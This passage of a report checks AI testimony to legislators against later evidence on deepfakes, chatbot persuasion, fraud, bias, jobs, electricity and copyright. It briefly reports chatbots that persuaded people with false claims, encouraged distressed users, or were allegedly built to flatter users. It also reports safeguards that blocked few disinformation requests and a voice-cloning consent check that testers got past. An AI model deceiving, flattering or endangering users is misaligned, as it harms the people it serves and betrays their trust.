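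On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, Democrats there began receiving a phone call in Joe Biden's voice telling them to save their votes for November. Scanlan (2024) estimated in *Testimony of David Scanlan, New Hampshire Secretary of State* that between 5,000 and 25,000 people received the call. He said nobody could know how many had stayed home, but turnout had set a record for a Democratic primary in which a sitting president was seeking a second term.

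Record turnout is weak evidence about the call's effect, because turnout might have been even higher without it. Biden's margin is better evidence. His name was not on the ballot, but he won on write-in votes by more than 50,000. He would still have won if all 25,000 people in Scanlan's highest estimate had meant to vote for him and stayed home.

Scanlan told the senators that a human impressionist could have made the same recording, but he was troubled by how easily someone with no technical background had done it. Blumenthal said the person who made it was a street magician. Scanlan thought the voters were protected mainly by timing, because reporters had gathered for the primary with little else to cover and officials could get a correction out at once. Blumenthal pointed out that there might be no local newspaper left to expose a fake in a city council race.

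Scanlan expected the prosecution to show where the law had gaps, and it did. Steven Kramer, the political consultant behind the call, admitted using AI to imitate Biden. Litterst reports in *Secretary of State Scanlan testifies in trial* that Kramer's defence called Scanlan as a witness. In June 2025 the jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate. The Federal Communications Commission had already fined him $6 million under its old rules against faking a caller's number, which proved more useful than election law.

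Ben Colman, whose company Reality Defender sells deepfake detection, told the same hearing that the next step would be live deepfakes aimed at one person, such as a call from a supposed boss on election day. Something similar has happened, though the known targets were officials rather than voters. In September 2024 someone posing as Ukraine's former foreign minister held a live video call with Senator Ben Cardin and asked him leading questions about the American election.

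### What happened in 2024

Jean Innes, chief executive of the Alan Turing Institute, warned the Lords of "mass disinformation, which we are already seeing". Researchers at the institute later looked for AI fakes that spread widely during the 2024 elections. They found 16 in the British general election campaign and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. They saw no sign that these had changed a result, and reached the same conclusion about the American election in November. But they said they had little data on how voters responded, and that some fakes had stirred up abuse of politicians and confused people about which content was real.

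Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton examined 78 political deepfakes that the magazine *Wired* had collected worldwide. Half were not meant to deceive. Some candidates, for example, used AI to speak to voters in other languages. Most of the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the major elections, but Meta had an interest in a low figure, and it covers only what the fact-checkers examined. American intelligence officials, who had no such interest, called AI an accelerant of foreign influence campaigns but not yet a revolutionary tool.

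This supports Cohn and Chilson. Marcus was right that outsiders would use the technology, since Russian, Iranian and Chinese groups all did. The Lords committee's worst case was interference that led to a long dispute over whether a national result was valid. That did not happen in Britain in July 2024, but it did in Romania that December, when the constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election. The intelligence files behind that decision mainly described coordinated TikTok accounts and paid influencers, so the case supports Chilson's view that distribution matters most.

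Deepfakes kept appearing in elections after 2024 but did not clearly decide any of them. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a deepfake news broadcast showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race, but she won easily.

Several witnesses feared that people caught on a genuine recording would call it fake. Steve Simon, Minnesota's secretary of state, called this the "liar's dividend", a term he took from the Brennan Center. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to invent a crowd at a Detroit airport. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the tactic on more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who dismissed a true scandal as misinformation regained some support among people who had read about it, but generally not among those who had seen it on video. The danger was therefore real, but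 video was still more convincing than Gupta suggested when he told senators that nobody would know what was real any more.

Simon also warned that chatbots would accidentally misinform voters because election rules differ from state to state. His warning held up, at least for the models of early 2024. That year, a group of election officials and researchers asked five leading models voters' questions and judged about half of the answers inaccurate.

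The period covered by Gupta's forecast ends in four years. He runs Deep Media, which sells detection software, so he stood to gain from a high forecast. He told senators that his definition of a deepfake excluded text, so studies of how much new writing on the web comes from AI cannot settle his claim. Nobody has a reliable count for images, audio and video together.

### The price of a propaganda campaign

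Jain, who ran the counter-disinformation company Logically, told the Lords that the Russian campaign aimed at the 2016 American election had cost at least $10 million, and that a private individual could now produce comparable material for $1,000. He also said models' safeguards had stopped only 15 per cent of the disinformation requests his company tried.

The first claim holds for writing. In a 2024 experiment by Josh Goldstein and colleagues, 24 per cent of Americans who read no articles agreed with the claims in a set of foreign propaganda articles, compared with 47 per cent of those who read the originals and 44 per cent of those who read versions written by GPT-3, a model from 2020. Morgan Wack and colleagues studied a Russian-linked website that began using OpenAI's models in September 2023. It then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers found them as persuasive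 as before.

But much of the Russian money went on running accounts that looked like Americans' and building audiences for them, and AI has not cut that cost ten-thousandfold. The 2016 campaign is also a poor benchmark for influence. Gregory Eady and colleagues matched Americans' Twitter feeds to surveys and found that 1 per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of exposure to the Russian accounts, and that there was no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. Matching the campaign for $1,000 might therefore achieve very little.

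The 15 per cent figure is harder to test because it depends on which requests Jain's staff made. OpenAI said that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the American candidates in the month before the 2024 vote. It did not say how many requests for deceptive text it had granted.

### Persuasion by conversation

Altman was concerned about conversations with AI, so evidence about fake videos and articles does not test his claim. Two large studies published in December 2025 did test it. In one, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,000 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for Harris or Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect earlier researchers had measured for campaign advertisements. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards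 Trump. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain to find out what makes chatbots persuasive. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and telling it how to argue raised it by up to 27 per cent. Altman and Senator Hawley had both worried about systems that could model each voter, but tailoring the arguments to the individual made much less difference. The chatbots persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the most persuasive versions also tended to make more false ones.

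These experiments support Altman's claims about what AI can do, but the participants had agreed to talk politics with a machine, and a campaign must first find voters willing to do that. Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues included that difficulty in a 2025 cost estimate. They put persuasion by chatbot at $48 to $74 for each voter won over, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaign methods, but found the ordinary methods much easier to scale up. A chatbot that people already consult every day would not face the problem of finding willing voters. That makes Marcus's warning about chatbots quietly shaping opinion more plausible now than his warning about outsiders, though no study has shown such influence affecting an election.

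### Sexual images

Senators were discussing elections, but the most common victims of deepfakes were women and girls. Colman told the April 2024 hearing that 98 per cent of deepfakes were pornographic and that nearly all the people shown were women. The transcript on Hendrix's site also records him saying that the 40 most popular sites for such videos had added over 143,000 in a year. The 98 per cent figure was probably too high even then as a share of all synthetic media, because researchers had mostly counted videos on sites that specialise in pornographic deepfakes, but his larger point was sound. After boys at a New Jersey school had made nude images of their classmates, Hawley asked whether a flood of sexual fakes was coming. Colman said it had come six months before.

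He also complained that pupils who did this often broke school rules but no law. Congress responded in May 2025 with the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. Few other cases of testimony on AI led as directly towards a federal statute.

The law did not stop the largest known episode. In the first days of January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, to digitally undress women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, around 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Fortune (2026) reported that European regulators had opened investigations into the chatbot.

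For child abuse imagery, the Lords committee relied on a June 2023 forecast from Stanford researchers that within a year it would become much easier to generate images indistinguishable from real ones. By October, the Internet Watch Foundation, the British charity that finds such material and has it taken down, had told the press that this was already happening. The charity confirmed 13 AI-made abuse videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025.

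American figures look far worse, but most of the reports behind them do not concern newly generated images. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received more than a million reports connected with AI in 2025, most of them from Amazon, which had found existing abuse images in data it had gathered to train models. The Stanford forecast was correct. The committee's worst case, in which the volume overwhelms the police, cannot yet be confirmed or ruled out, because there are no published figures on how much time police spend checking whether a child in an image exists.

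### Cloned voices and fraud

Marcus predicted that criminals would create "counterfeit people". Later in 2023, Jennifer DeStefano and Gary Schildhorn told senators about calls that seemed to come from their children. Neither case proves that the caller cloned a voice, since a frightened parent may mistake a stranger's crying for a child's, but later research makes cloning quite plausible. In a study published in 2025, Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid played people real and cloned voices. Listeners took a clone for the person it copied about 80 per cent of the time, and recognised a voice as AI-made only about 60 per cent of the time.

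Businesses have lost much larger sums in single cases. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants, including the finance chief, were deepfakes.

Official statistics rarely record how a fraudster made a call. In its report on internet crime in 2025, the FBI counted about 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of almost $900 million, or around 4 per cent of the nearly $21 billion that victims reported losing to all internet crime. The true share could be higher, because many victims never learn that a voice was synthetic, or lower, because some blame AI without evidence. Marcus's prediction held up, but cloned voices still account for a small part of recorded fraud.

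Zohaib Ahmed, whose company Resemble AI sells voice cloning, told the April hearing that its consent checks left "no way" for a user to upload someone else's recording and clone the voice. A year later, *Consumer Reports* tested six cloning services. Four asked users for little more than a promise that they had permission. Resemble was one of the two that did more, but the testers bypassed its check by playing a recording into the microphone. The product may have changed since the hearing, but Ahmed's claim was too strong.

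### Hiring and policing

In March 2023, Merve Hickok asked legislators to hear from people whom facial recognition had misidentified or whom biased software had denied work. Such people already existed. Detroit police had arrested Robert Williams in 2020 for a theft he did not commit, after software matched his driving licence photograph to a blurred image of the thief. The city settled his lawsuit in 2024 and agreed that officers would no longer arrest anyone on a face match alone. The tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a federal claim that its software automatically rejected female job applicants aged 55 or over and male applicants aged 60 or over.

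Marcus told senators that current systems "continue to perpetuate bias". He was talking about prejudice that an LLM can absorb from its training text without anyone intending it, unlike the iTutorGroup software, which followed a rule that somebody had written. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington gave three models more than 500 real CVs and changed only the names. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85 per cent of the tests and names associated with Black people in 9 per cent. In 2025, Jiafu An and colleagues tested five other models on about 361,000 invented CVs. Those models scored women slightly higher than equally qualified men, but Black men lower than white men. Marcus's claim held up, although the direction of the bias varies from model to model, which makes it hard for a lawmaker to write one correction for all of them.

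Josh Lannin's employer, Workday, is the defendant in the most closely watched case. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software without success, and claims that the software screens out older, Black and disabled applicants. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let other applicants over 40 join his age claim. Workday denies that its software discriminates, and the ruling did not decide whether it does.

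In May 2023, Lindsey Chiswick of the Metropolitan Police and Tony Mansfield of the National Physical Laboratory testified to British MPs about police use of facial recognition. Mansfield had just tested the system the force uses on live crowds. He found no significant difference between ethnic groups at the setting the force used, but more false matches for Black people when he lowered the threshold for declaring a match.

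Another system showed the same pattern. In December 2025 the Home Office published the laboratory's tests of the software that police use to search their national database of custody photographs. At a lower threshold it wrongly matched white people in 0.04 per cent of searches, Asian people in 4 per cent and Black people in 5.5 per cent, rising to 9.9 per cent for Black women. Police chiefs had learned of the bias in 2024 and raised the threshold, but reversed the change after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The evidence given to MPs was accurate for the system they asked about, but a reader could easily have taken it as reassurance about police facial recognition in general.

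Rumman Chowdhury and Margaret Mitchell mostly asked Congress for outside testing and better documentation, which are requests that this report does not score. Chowdhury also told the House Science Committee in June 2023 that AI is not inherently neutral or trustworthy. The custody photograph tests support that claim, and they also show that a good test does not help if the people running the system prefer the biased setting.

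### Chatbots and vulnerable users

Marcus told senators that a chatbot "seems to have played a role" in a person's decision to commit suicide. He said it had asked why the person had not acted sooner and had never suggested human help. The person was a Belgian man who died that year, and whose widow blamed his death on weeks of conversation with a chatbot. Marcus also described a system, available to millions of children, that had advised a tester posing as a 13-year-old on lying to her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man. Few senators took up either case, since the hearing was mostly about licensing, elections and jobs.

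These warnings turned out to be among the most important of the day. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or over a million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This is not evidence that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal, since any service that large will hear from many people in crisis, but many lives may depend on how well it answers.

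Families have sued OpenAI over several deaths. One suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED, for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, that ChatGPT had convinced the boy that a person of his character was bound to suffer. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, had filed a dozen such suits with other lawyers before adding four more in October 2026. A California court is handling many of them together.

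Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, on 1 June 2026, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names Altman personally as a defendant. The accompanying statement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits. In November Oregon sued for $2.035 billion, as announced in the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026). Oregon is also seeking a court order for stronger safeguards, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). California's suit in the same month was about the Hugging Face break-in.

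*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares the eight October complaints. The complaints mainly allege that OpenAI promised safety, especially to parents, while ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. The states also allege that the company collected children's data without proper consent and designed some models to flatter users and imitate human feeling to keep them talking. Iowa added a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. The eight states share lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical, so the complaints should not count as eight separate investigations that reached the same conclusion.

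OpenAI says it has built protections for children and will keep improving them. The Associated Press, in Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), noted that all the incidents in the complaints may have happened before August 2026, when the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, tested that version and reported in October that some of its protections did not work as intended.

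Marcus's claim has held up as he stated it, because chatbots have repeatedly given dangerous answers to people in distress. It is still unclear whether they caused particular deaths, and the states' lawsuits may not settle the question. Under consumer protection law, a state can generally win by proving that a company misled the public about safety, without proving that a chatbot caused a death. The families have a harder task, because they must persuade a court that a person would probably have lived if ChatGPT had answered differently.

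## Claims about jobs, productivity and electricity

Senator Blumenthal told the three witnesses on 16 May 2023 that perhaps his biggest nightmare was a new industrial revolution that would put millions of people out of work, and asked what they thought. According to Hendrix's transcript, Altman expected a significant effect that was "very difficult to predict". He said GPT-4 would entirely automate some jobs and create others that OpenAI believed would be much better. Montgomery, of IBM, said AI would change every job.

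Marcus thought that although new technology had always brought new professions, this history was a poor guide to AI's effects. He expected AGI to eventually replace a large fraction of human jobs, but said nobody knew whether this would take ten years or a hundred. Altman agreed that very powerful systems would change the job market, but was more confident that people would keep finding new things to do.

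In September, Jean Innes told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee to watch for short-term effects on the labour market, "because they are likely to come quickly". That November, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu argued before the Senate's homeland security committee that companies could use AI either to replace workers or to make them more useful, and that the industry was leaning too far towards replacement.

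Unions gave little testimony that can be checked against later events. The union leaders at Schumer's closed forum on the workforce mainly asked for workers to have a say in how employers introduce AI.

| Witness | Claim | Subject | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innes, September 2023 | Effects on the labour market are likely to come quickly | Timing | Partly borne out |
| Marcus, May 2023 | AGI will replace a large fraction of human jobs | Timing and total employment | Still open |
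| Altman, May 2023 | Future jobs will be far better | Total employment | Not checkable |
| Montgomery, May 2023 | AI will change every job | Total employment | Not checkable |
| Altman, May 2023 | GPT-4 will automate some jobs away entirely | Particular groups | Partly borne out |
| Acemoglu, November 2023 | The effect depends on whether companies use AI to replace workers or assist them | Particular groups | Partly borne out |

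### Total employment

Blumenthal's nightmare of mass unemployment has not come true so far. That does not contradict these witnesses, because none of them predicted it would by 2026.

The most detailed American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026). Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work an LLM could do and split them into five groups. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group. The sample contains only firms that survived the whole period, so it probably overstates employment growth.

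Studies of Canada and France show no general collapse in employment either. In *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. In *Generative AI*, a post for the Banque de France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026) found no significant difference in total employment between French firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

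Testing Altman's claim about GPT-4 requires evidence about particular jobs, and companies' own announcements are unreliable. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna said that a customer service assistant built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In 2025 its chief executive admitted that quality had suffered, and the company began recruiting people again. Two weeks before Montgomery testified, IBM's chief executive said that AI could replace about 7,800 back-office jobs over five years. In 2025 he said it had replaced a few hundred people in human resources, while IBM's total employment had grown. AI has taken over some jobs, but companies have found it harder to replace people than they first suggested.

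DG Trésor, the French finance ministry's economics department, warned in June 2026 that companies sometimes blame AI for layoffs they are making for other reasons. Adding up the layoffs that employers attribute to AI would therefore give a poor estimate of its effect on jobs.

### Young workers

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the largest change among workers aged 22 to 25. In the two most exposed groups of occupations, employment at that age fell by about 11 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew by about 10 per cent. Comparing the two gives the study's headline figure:

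0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with their peers' employment in less exposed jobs. Part of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, and employers may have cut junior jobs for other reasons, so the figure doesn't measure how many jobs AI destroyed. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025, so it has widened. It comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, with little sign of more dismissals, and base pay has hardly changed. Employment fell mostly in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them, and was flat or rising where they mainly use it to help with their own work. This fits Acemoglu's argument, though the distinction is based on how people use Anthropic's Claude, which may not be typical of how employers use AI.

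In France, too, Bergeaud and colleagues found that since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in the occupations most exposed to generative AI. The study covered more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026), and Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reported about 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts were also ending, so the number of people employed did not clearly fall. An Irish government report, covered by Gizmodo, also found that employers had adjusted mainly by changing whom they hired, with little displacement of existing staff.

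These findings explain how a young person could be right that AI has made it harder to get a first job, even though national employment figures look healthy. They also support Innes, who expected effects soon but gave no numbers. Her claim gets only a partial verdict because researchers disagree about whether AI caused the change.

### Whether AI is the cause

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the American government's monthly household survey to examine unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates are looking for work. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump from earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking makes the rate nearly two percentage points higher,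 but this broader rate did not rise significantly either.

This does not necessarily conflict with the Stanford result. A graduate who fails to become a programmer may take a job in a shop, which lowers employment in an exposed occupation without adding to unemployment. The household survey is also much smaller than the payroll sample, so it could miss a moderate effect. But the payroll sample has a larger share of large firms and exposed occupations than the American economy, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is smaller in national surveys.

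Canadian researchers have found more reason to doubt that AI caused the decline in youth hiring. A November 2026 Statistics Canada study, covered in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, found that young people's hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. Bank of Canada economists did find that unemployed people in highly exposed occupations had more trouble finding work than others, but they described a rise in risk since 2019, three years before ChatGPT. *The Weakest Link*, by the Canadian research centre CSLS, attributes part of the weakness in young people's job market to the slowing economy.

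The effects of remote work are especially difficult to separate from those of AI. The jobs an LLM can do are often ones people can do from home, and a company that learned to manage staff remotely during the pandemic may also have learned to hire abroad. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reported a 28 per cent fall in junior hiring in French office occupations and linked it to how easily remote jobs can be automated. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that graduates' unemployment in 2026 was higher where remote work was more common. The same pattern would appear if employers were moving the work overseas.

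Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation and several others. The gap remained when they accounted for remote work and occupations' sensitivity to interest rates, and when they excluded technology companies and computer occupations. It shrank when they accounted for education. Their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), describes the findings as descriptive patterns, not estimates of what AI caused. They also report that their results became more sensitive to technical choices after they improved the data, at least in estimates that account for changes in each firm's overall hiring.

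It is hard to decide whether to control for education. Occupations that require a degree depend heavily on knowledge that people can write down, which is what LLMs learn. If AI replaces that kind of knowledge, comparing only occupations with similar education levels would hide part of the damage.

A more direct test would compare firms that adopt AI with similar firms that do not. But growing firms may adopt it sooner, and a firm that has not adopted it may stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to improve. Brookings has described research on AI and the labour market as still at an early stage. The explanation that AI is reducing entry-level hiring has gained support since 2025, particularly because the gap kept growing after interest rates peaked, but the evidence is not strong enough to judge Innes's claim fully.

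### The growth promised to Congress

On 4 June 2024, the Joint Economic Committee asked whether AI could help the United States pay for an ageing population. The committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance* (2024) records Vice Chairman David Schweikert asking Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute how AI would affect American growth. Thierer said estimates varied widely, with a low end of "at least 1.2 percent annually", and cited another forecast that AI would contribute $15.7 trillion to the world economy.

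The official record gives the date of that second forecast as 2020, which had already passed. It must be a slip for 2030, the date in a 2017 forecast by the consultancy PwC with the same number. The 1.2 per cent matches a 2018 estimate by McKinsey, another consultancy. Both estimates covered the whole world and predated ChatGPT, so they were weak evidence of what generative AI would do for the United States. Thierer wanted a moratorium on new AI regulation, and large expected benefits helped his argument.

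Official figures do not yet show a boost of that size. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), which is about the average annual growth since 1947. American productivity grew by about 1.5 per cent a year between 2007 and 2019, so adding 1.2 points would have produced 2.7 per cent. Growth has improved since the 2010s, but the national total does not show how much of the improvement came from AI.

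The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter, according to Axios (November 2026), partly because companies invested heavily in AI. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if the computers inside it never make anyone more productive. Thierer promised growth from using AI, so growth from this investment does not show he was right.

His forecast runs to 2030, and economists who study AI disagree about whether it is realistic. Fortune (2026) described a long public argument between Acemoglu, who estimates a small productivity gain, and Erik Brynjolfsson, who expects a much larger one. In 2024 Acemoglu estimated that AI would add a total of at most about 0.7 per cent to productivity over ten years. He reached this figure by multiplying the share of tasks that companies could profitably hand to AI by the savings on each task. Models can now do many more tasks, which weakens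 his estimate of that share. Brynjolfsson argues that the gains appear late because companies must first spend years reorganising their work, as factories did when they switched from steam to electric motors.

### What companies have gained

Firm surveys suggest that many companies are still at this early stage. Genre and Parpais (2026) surveyed about 7,000 French firms with at least 20 employees about generative AI between late February and early April 2026. Two-thirds used it, mostly in support functions, and use was more common among large firms. Of the users, 31 per cent, or about a fifth of all the firms, said they had already seen productivity gains. The firms expected larger gains over the next three years and a moderately negative effect on employment.

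Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for a study published in early 2026. More than 80 per cent said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three years.

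Another survey, Banque de France (2026), appears to show the opposite for jobs. In the euro area, manufacturers and service companies that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth. The results may differ because Genre and Parpais asked firms how AI would affect their employment, while Banque de France compared heavy users with light users, and a company that is already expanding may be more willing to invest in new technology.

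Managers' impressions of productivity can also be wrong. In an early 2025 METR experiment, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random half. They took 19 per cent longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. The sample was small and the tools have improved a great deal, so the result is weak evidence of AI's effect today. It is still a reason to prefer measured output to the share of managers who report a gain.

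Researchers have measured productivity gains in some jobs. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that customer support staff at a software company resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour when the company gave them an AI assistant. The least experienced staff gained about twice that. The assistant, which used a GPT-3 model, gave the kind of help with tasks that Altman had described to senators.

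Programming is the clearest industry-level case. Innes told the Lords that LLMs could write code and that a shortage of programmers was a bottleneck in the labour market. By March 2026 INSEE (2026), the French statistics office, had reported falling employment and rising value added in computer programming in both France and the United States. Fewer people were producing more, as AI's supporters had promised, and in both countries the job losses were likely to fall on young people entering the profession. Some of the change may reflect overhiring during the pandemic, so it is hard to say how much of the gain is due to AI.

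### Hospitals

Brian Miller, a hospital doctor, made more specific claims to the Joint Economic Committee than Thierer did. He said hospital productivity had been flat or falling in most of the previous 25 years, and doctors spent six hours a day on charting. He said AI could write the notes while the doctor talked to the patient. Miller also thought it could help a radiologist who read 10 CT scans an hour read 12 or 14.

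In a trial published in 2025, Paul Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to one of two AI note-taking systems or to neither. One system cut the time spent on each note by about 10 per cent compared with having neither. The other made no clear difference. If a doctor really spent six hours a day on charting, a 10 per cent cut would save 36 minutes a day, which is useful but modest.

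Miller's hopes for medical images have better support, although the best evidence is for mammograms, not CT scans. A Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women found that AI cut radiologists' readings by 44 per cent without missing more cancers. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden, and the AI saved work mainly by choosing which ones needed only one reader. American hospitals typically use one radiologist per mammogram already, so they could not save as much work in the same way.

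Schweikert asked Miller whether he saw a world in which AI could write a prescription, and Miller replied, "Absolutely." In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews some prescriptions for chronic conditions. The pilot partly supports Miller's claims about what AI could do in medicine. It is still unknown whether AI will solve the hospital industry's productivity problem, which was his larger hope.

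### Electricity

Ben Fowke, interim chief executive of American Electric Power (AEP), testified at a Senate energy committee hearing on 21 May 2024 about the expected growth in demand for power. American electricity use had barely changed for about 15 years. Three weeks before the hearing, Fowke had told investors that customers, mostly data centres, had made commitments that would add 15 gigawatts of demand by 2030. AEP's peak demand at the time was about 35 gigawatts.

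The main global forecast available to the senators came from the International Energy Agency. In January 2024 it projected that data centres, AI and cryptocurrency would use between 620 and 1,050 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2026, up from 460 in 2022. Its central estimate was about 800.

According to Enlit World (April 2026), the IEA found that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. That figure leaves out cryptocurrency, for which the 2024 forecast had allowed about 160 terawatt-hours by 2026. Data centre use grew by about 17 per cent in 2025, and another year at that rate would give:

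485 × 1.17 + 160 ≈ 730 terawatt-hours

Demand in 2026 will therefore probably fall within the IEA's range but below its central estimate and well short of the top, though the full year's data are needed to confirm this. It may still reach the higher figure, but later than forecast. Asianet Newsable (November 2026) reported that the IEA now expects data centres to use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, and that AI facilities account for about three-quarters of the increase.

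American electricity demand has started to grow again, by roughly 2 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025 according to the Energy Information Administration. Witnesses who told Congress that demand would no longer stay flat were right, though factories, electric heating and hot weather also raised it. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres used 4.4 per cent of American electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7 and 12 per cent by 2028. The range is wide because the researchers could not know how many AI chips companies would buy or how heavily they would use them.

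AEP's forecast can't be checked until 2030, but by October 2025 the company had signed agreements for 28 gigawatts of new demand by the end of the decade, nearly double what Fowke had announced. Signed agreements are better evidence than enquiries, since developers often ask several utilities to supply a project they will build only once. But the agreements don't guarantee that the electricity will be used, and the IEA says planned projects in Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what local grids can support.

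Much of the early demand in Ohio was speculative. AEP's subsidiary there had received enquiries from data centres for more than 30 gigawatts. In 2025 the state's regulators made new data centres pay for at least 85 per cent of the power they reserved, even if they used less. The enquiries then fell to about 13 gigawatts.

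## Claims about copyright and training data

On 12 September 2023 Ben Brooks, head of public policy at the image-generator company Stability AI, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that language models "are not storing the data that they have reviewed". He also said his company believed that fair use, the American doctrine allowing some copying without permission, protected training models on other people's work. OpenAI told the committee in writing that nobody could train a leading model without copyrighted material. In Washington, artists, publishers and broadcasters rejected the fair use claim and predicted damage to their trades.

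Whether models store text, whether the law allows training, and whether developers could do without copyrighted material are separate questions. A developer might win or lose in court whether its model stores a whole novel or nothing.

| Witness | Claim | Kind | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Brooks, September 2023 | Language models do not store their training data | Technical | Partly borne out |
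| Brooks and Matthew Sag, July 2023 | Training is generally fair use in the United States | Legal | Still open |
| Roger Lynch, January 2024 | Training on publishers' work without permission is not fair use | Legal | Still open |
| OpenAI, written evidence to the Lords | Leading models need copyrighted material | Economic | Borne out |
| Karla Ortiz, July 2023 | Image generators compete with the artists whose work trained them | Economic | Partly borne out |
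| Danielle Coffey, January 2024 | AI answers can replace the articles they draw on | Economic | Partly borne out |
| Lynch, January 2024 | Many media companies will fail before the courts decide | Economic | Still open |

### What a model retains

During training, a model processes a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the real next token more likely. When a passage appears only once, adjustments from billions of other passages mostly override its effect, and the model keeps only general patterns of language and fact. When it appears many times, as passages from a famous novel do across the internet, the adjustments can add up until the model assigns each successive word a probability close to 1. Anyone who supplies the opening may then get the rest. Researchers call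 this memorisation, and they do not fully understand why models memorise some texts and not others.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured it in 14 models and 200 books. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. That probability is the product of 50 smaller ones, so it falls quickly. If the model gives each correct token a 90 per cent chance, the result is:

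0.9<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.005, or about one try in 200

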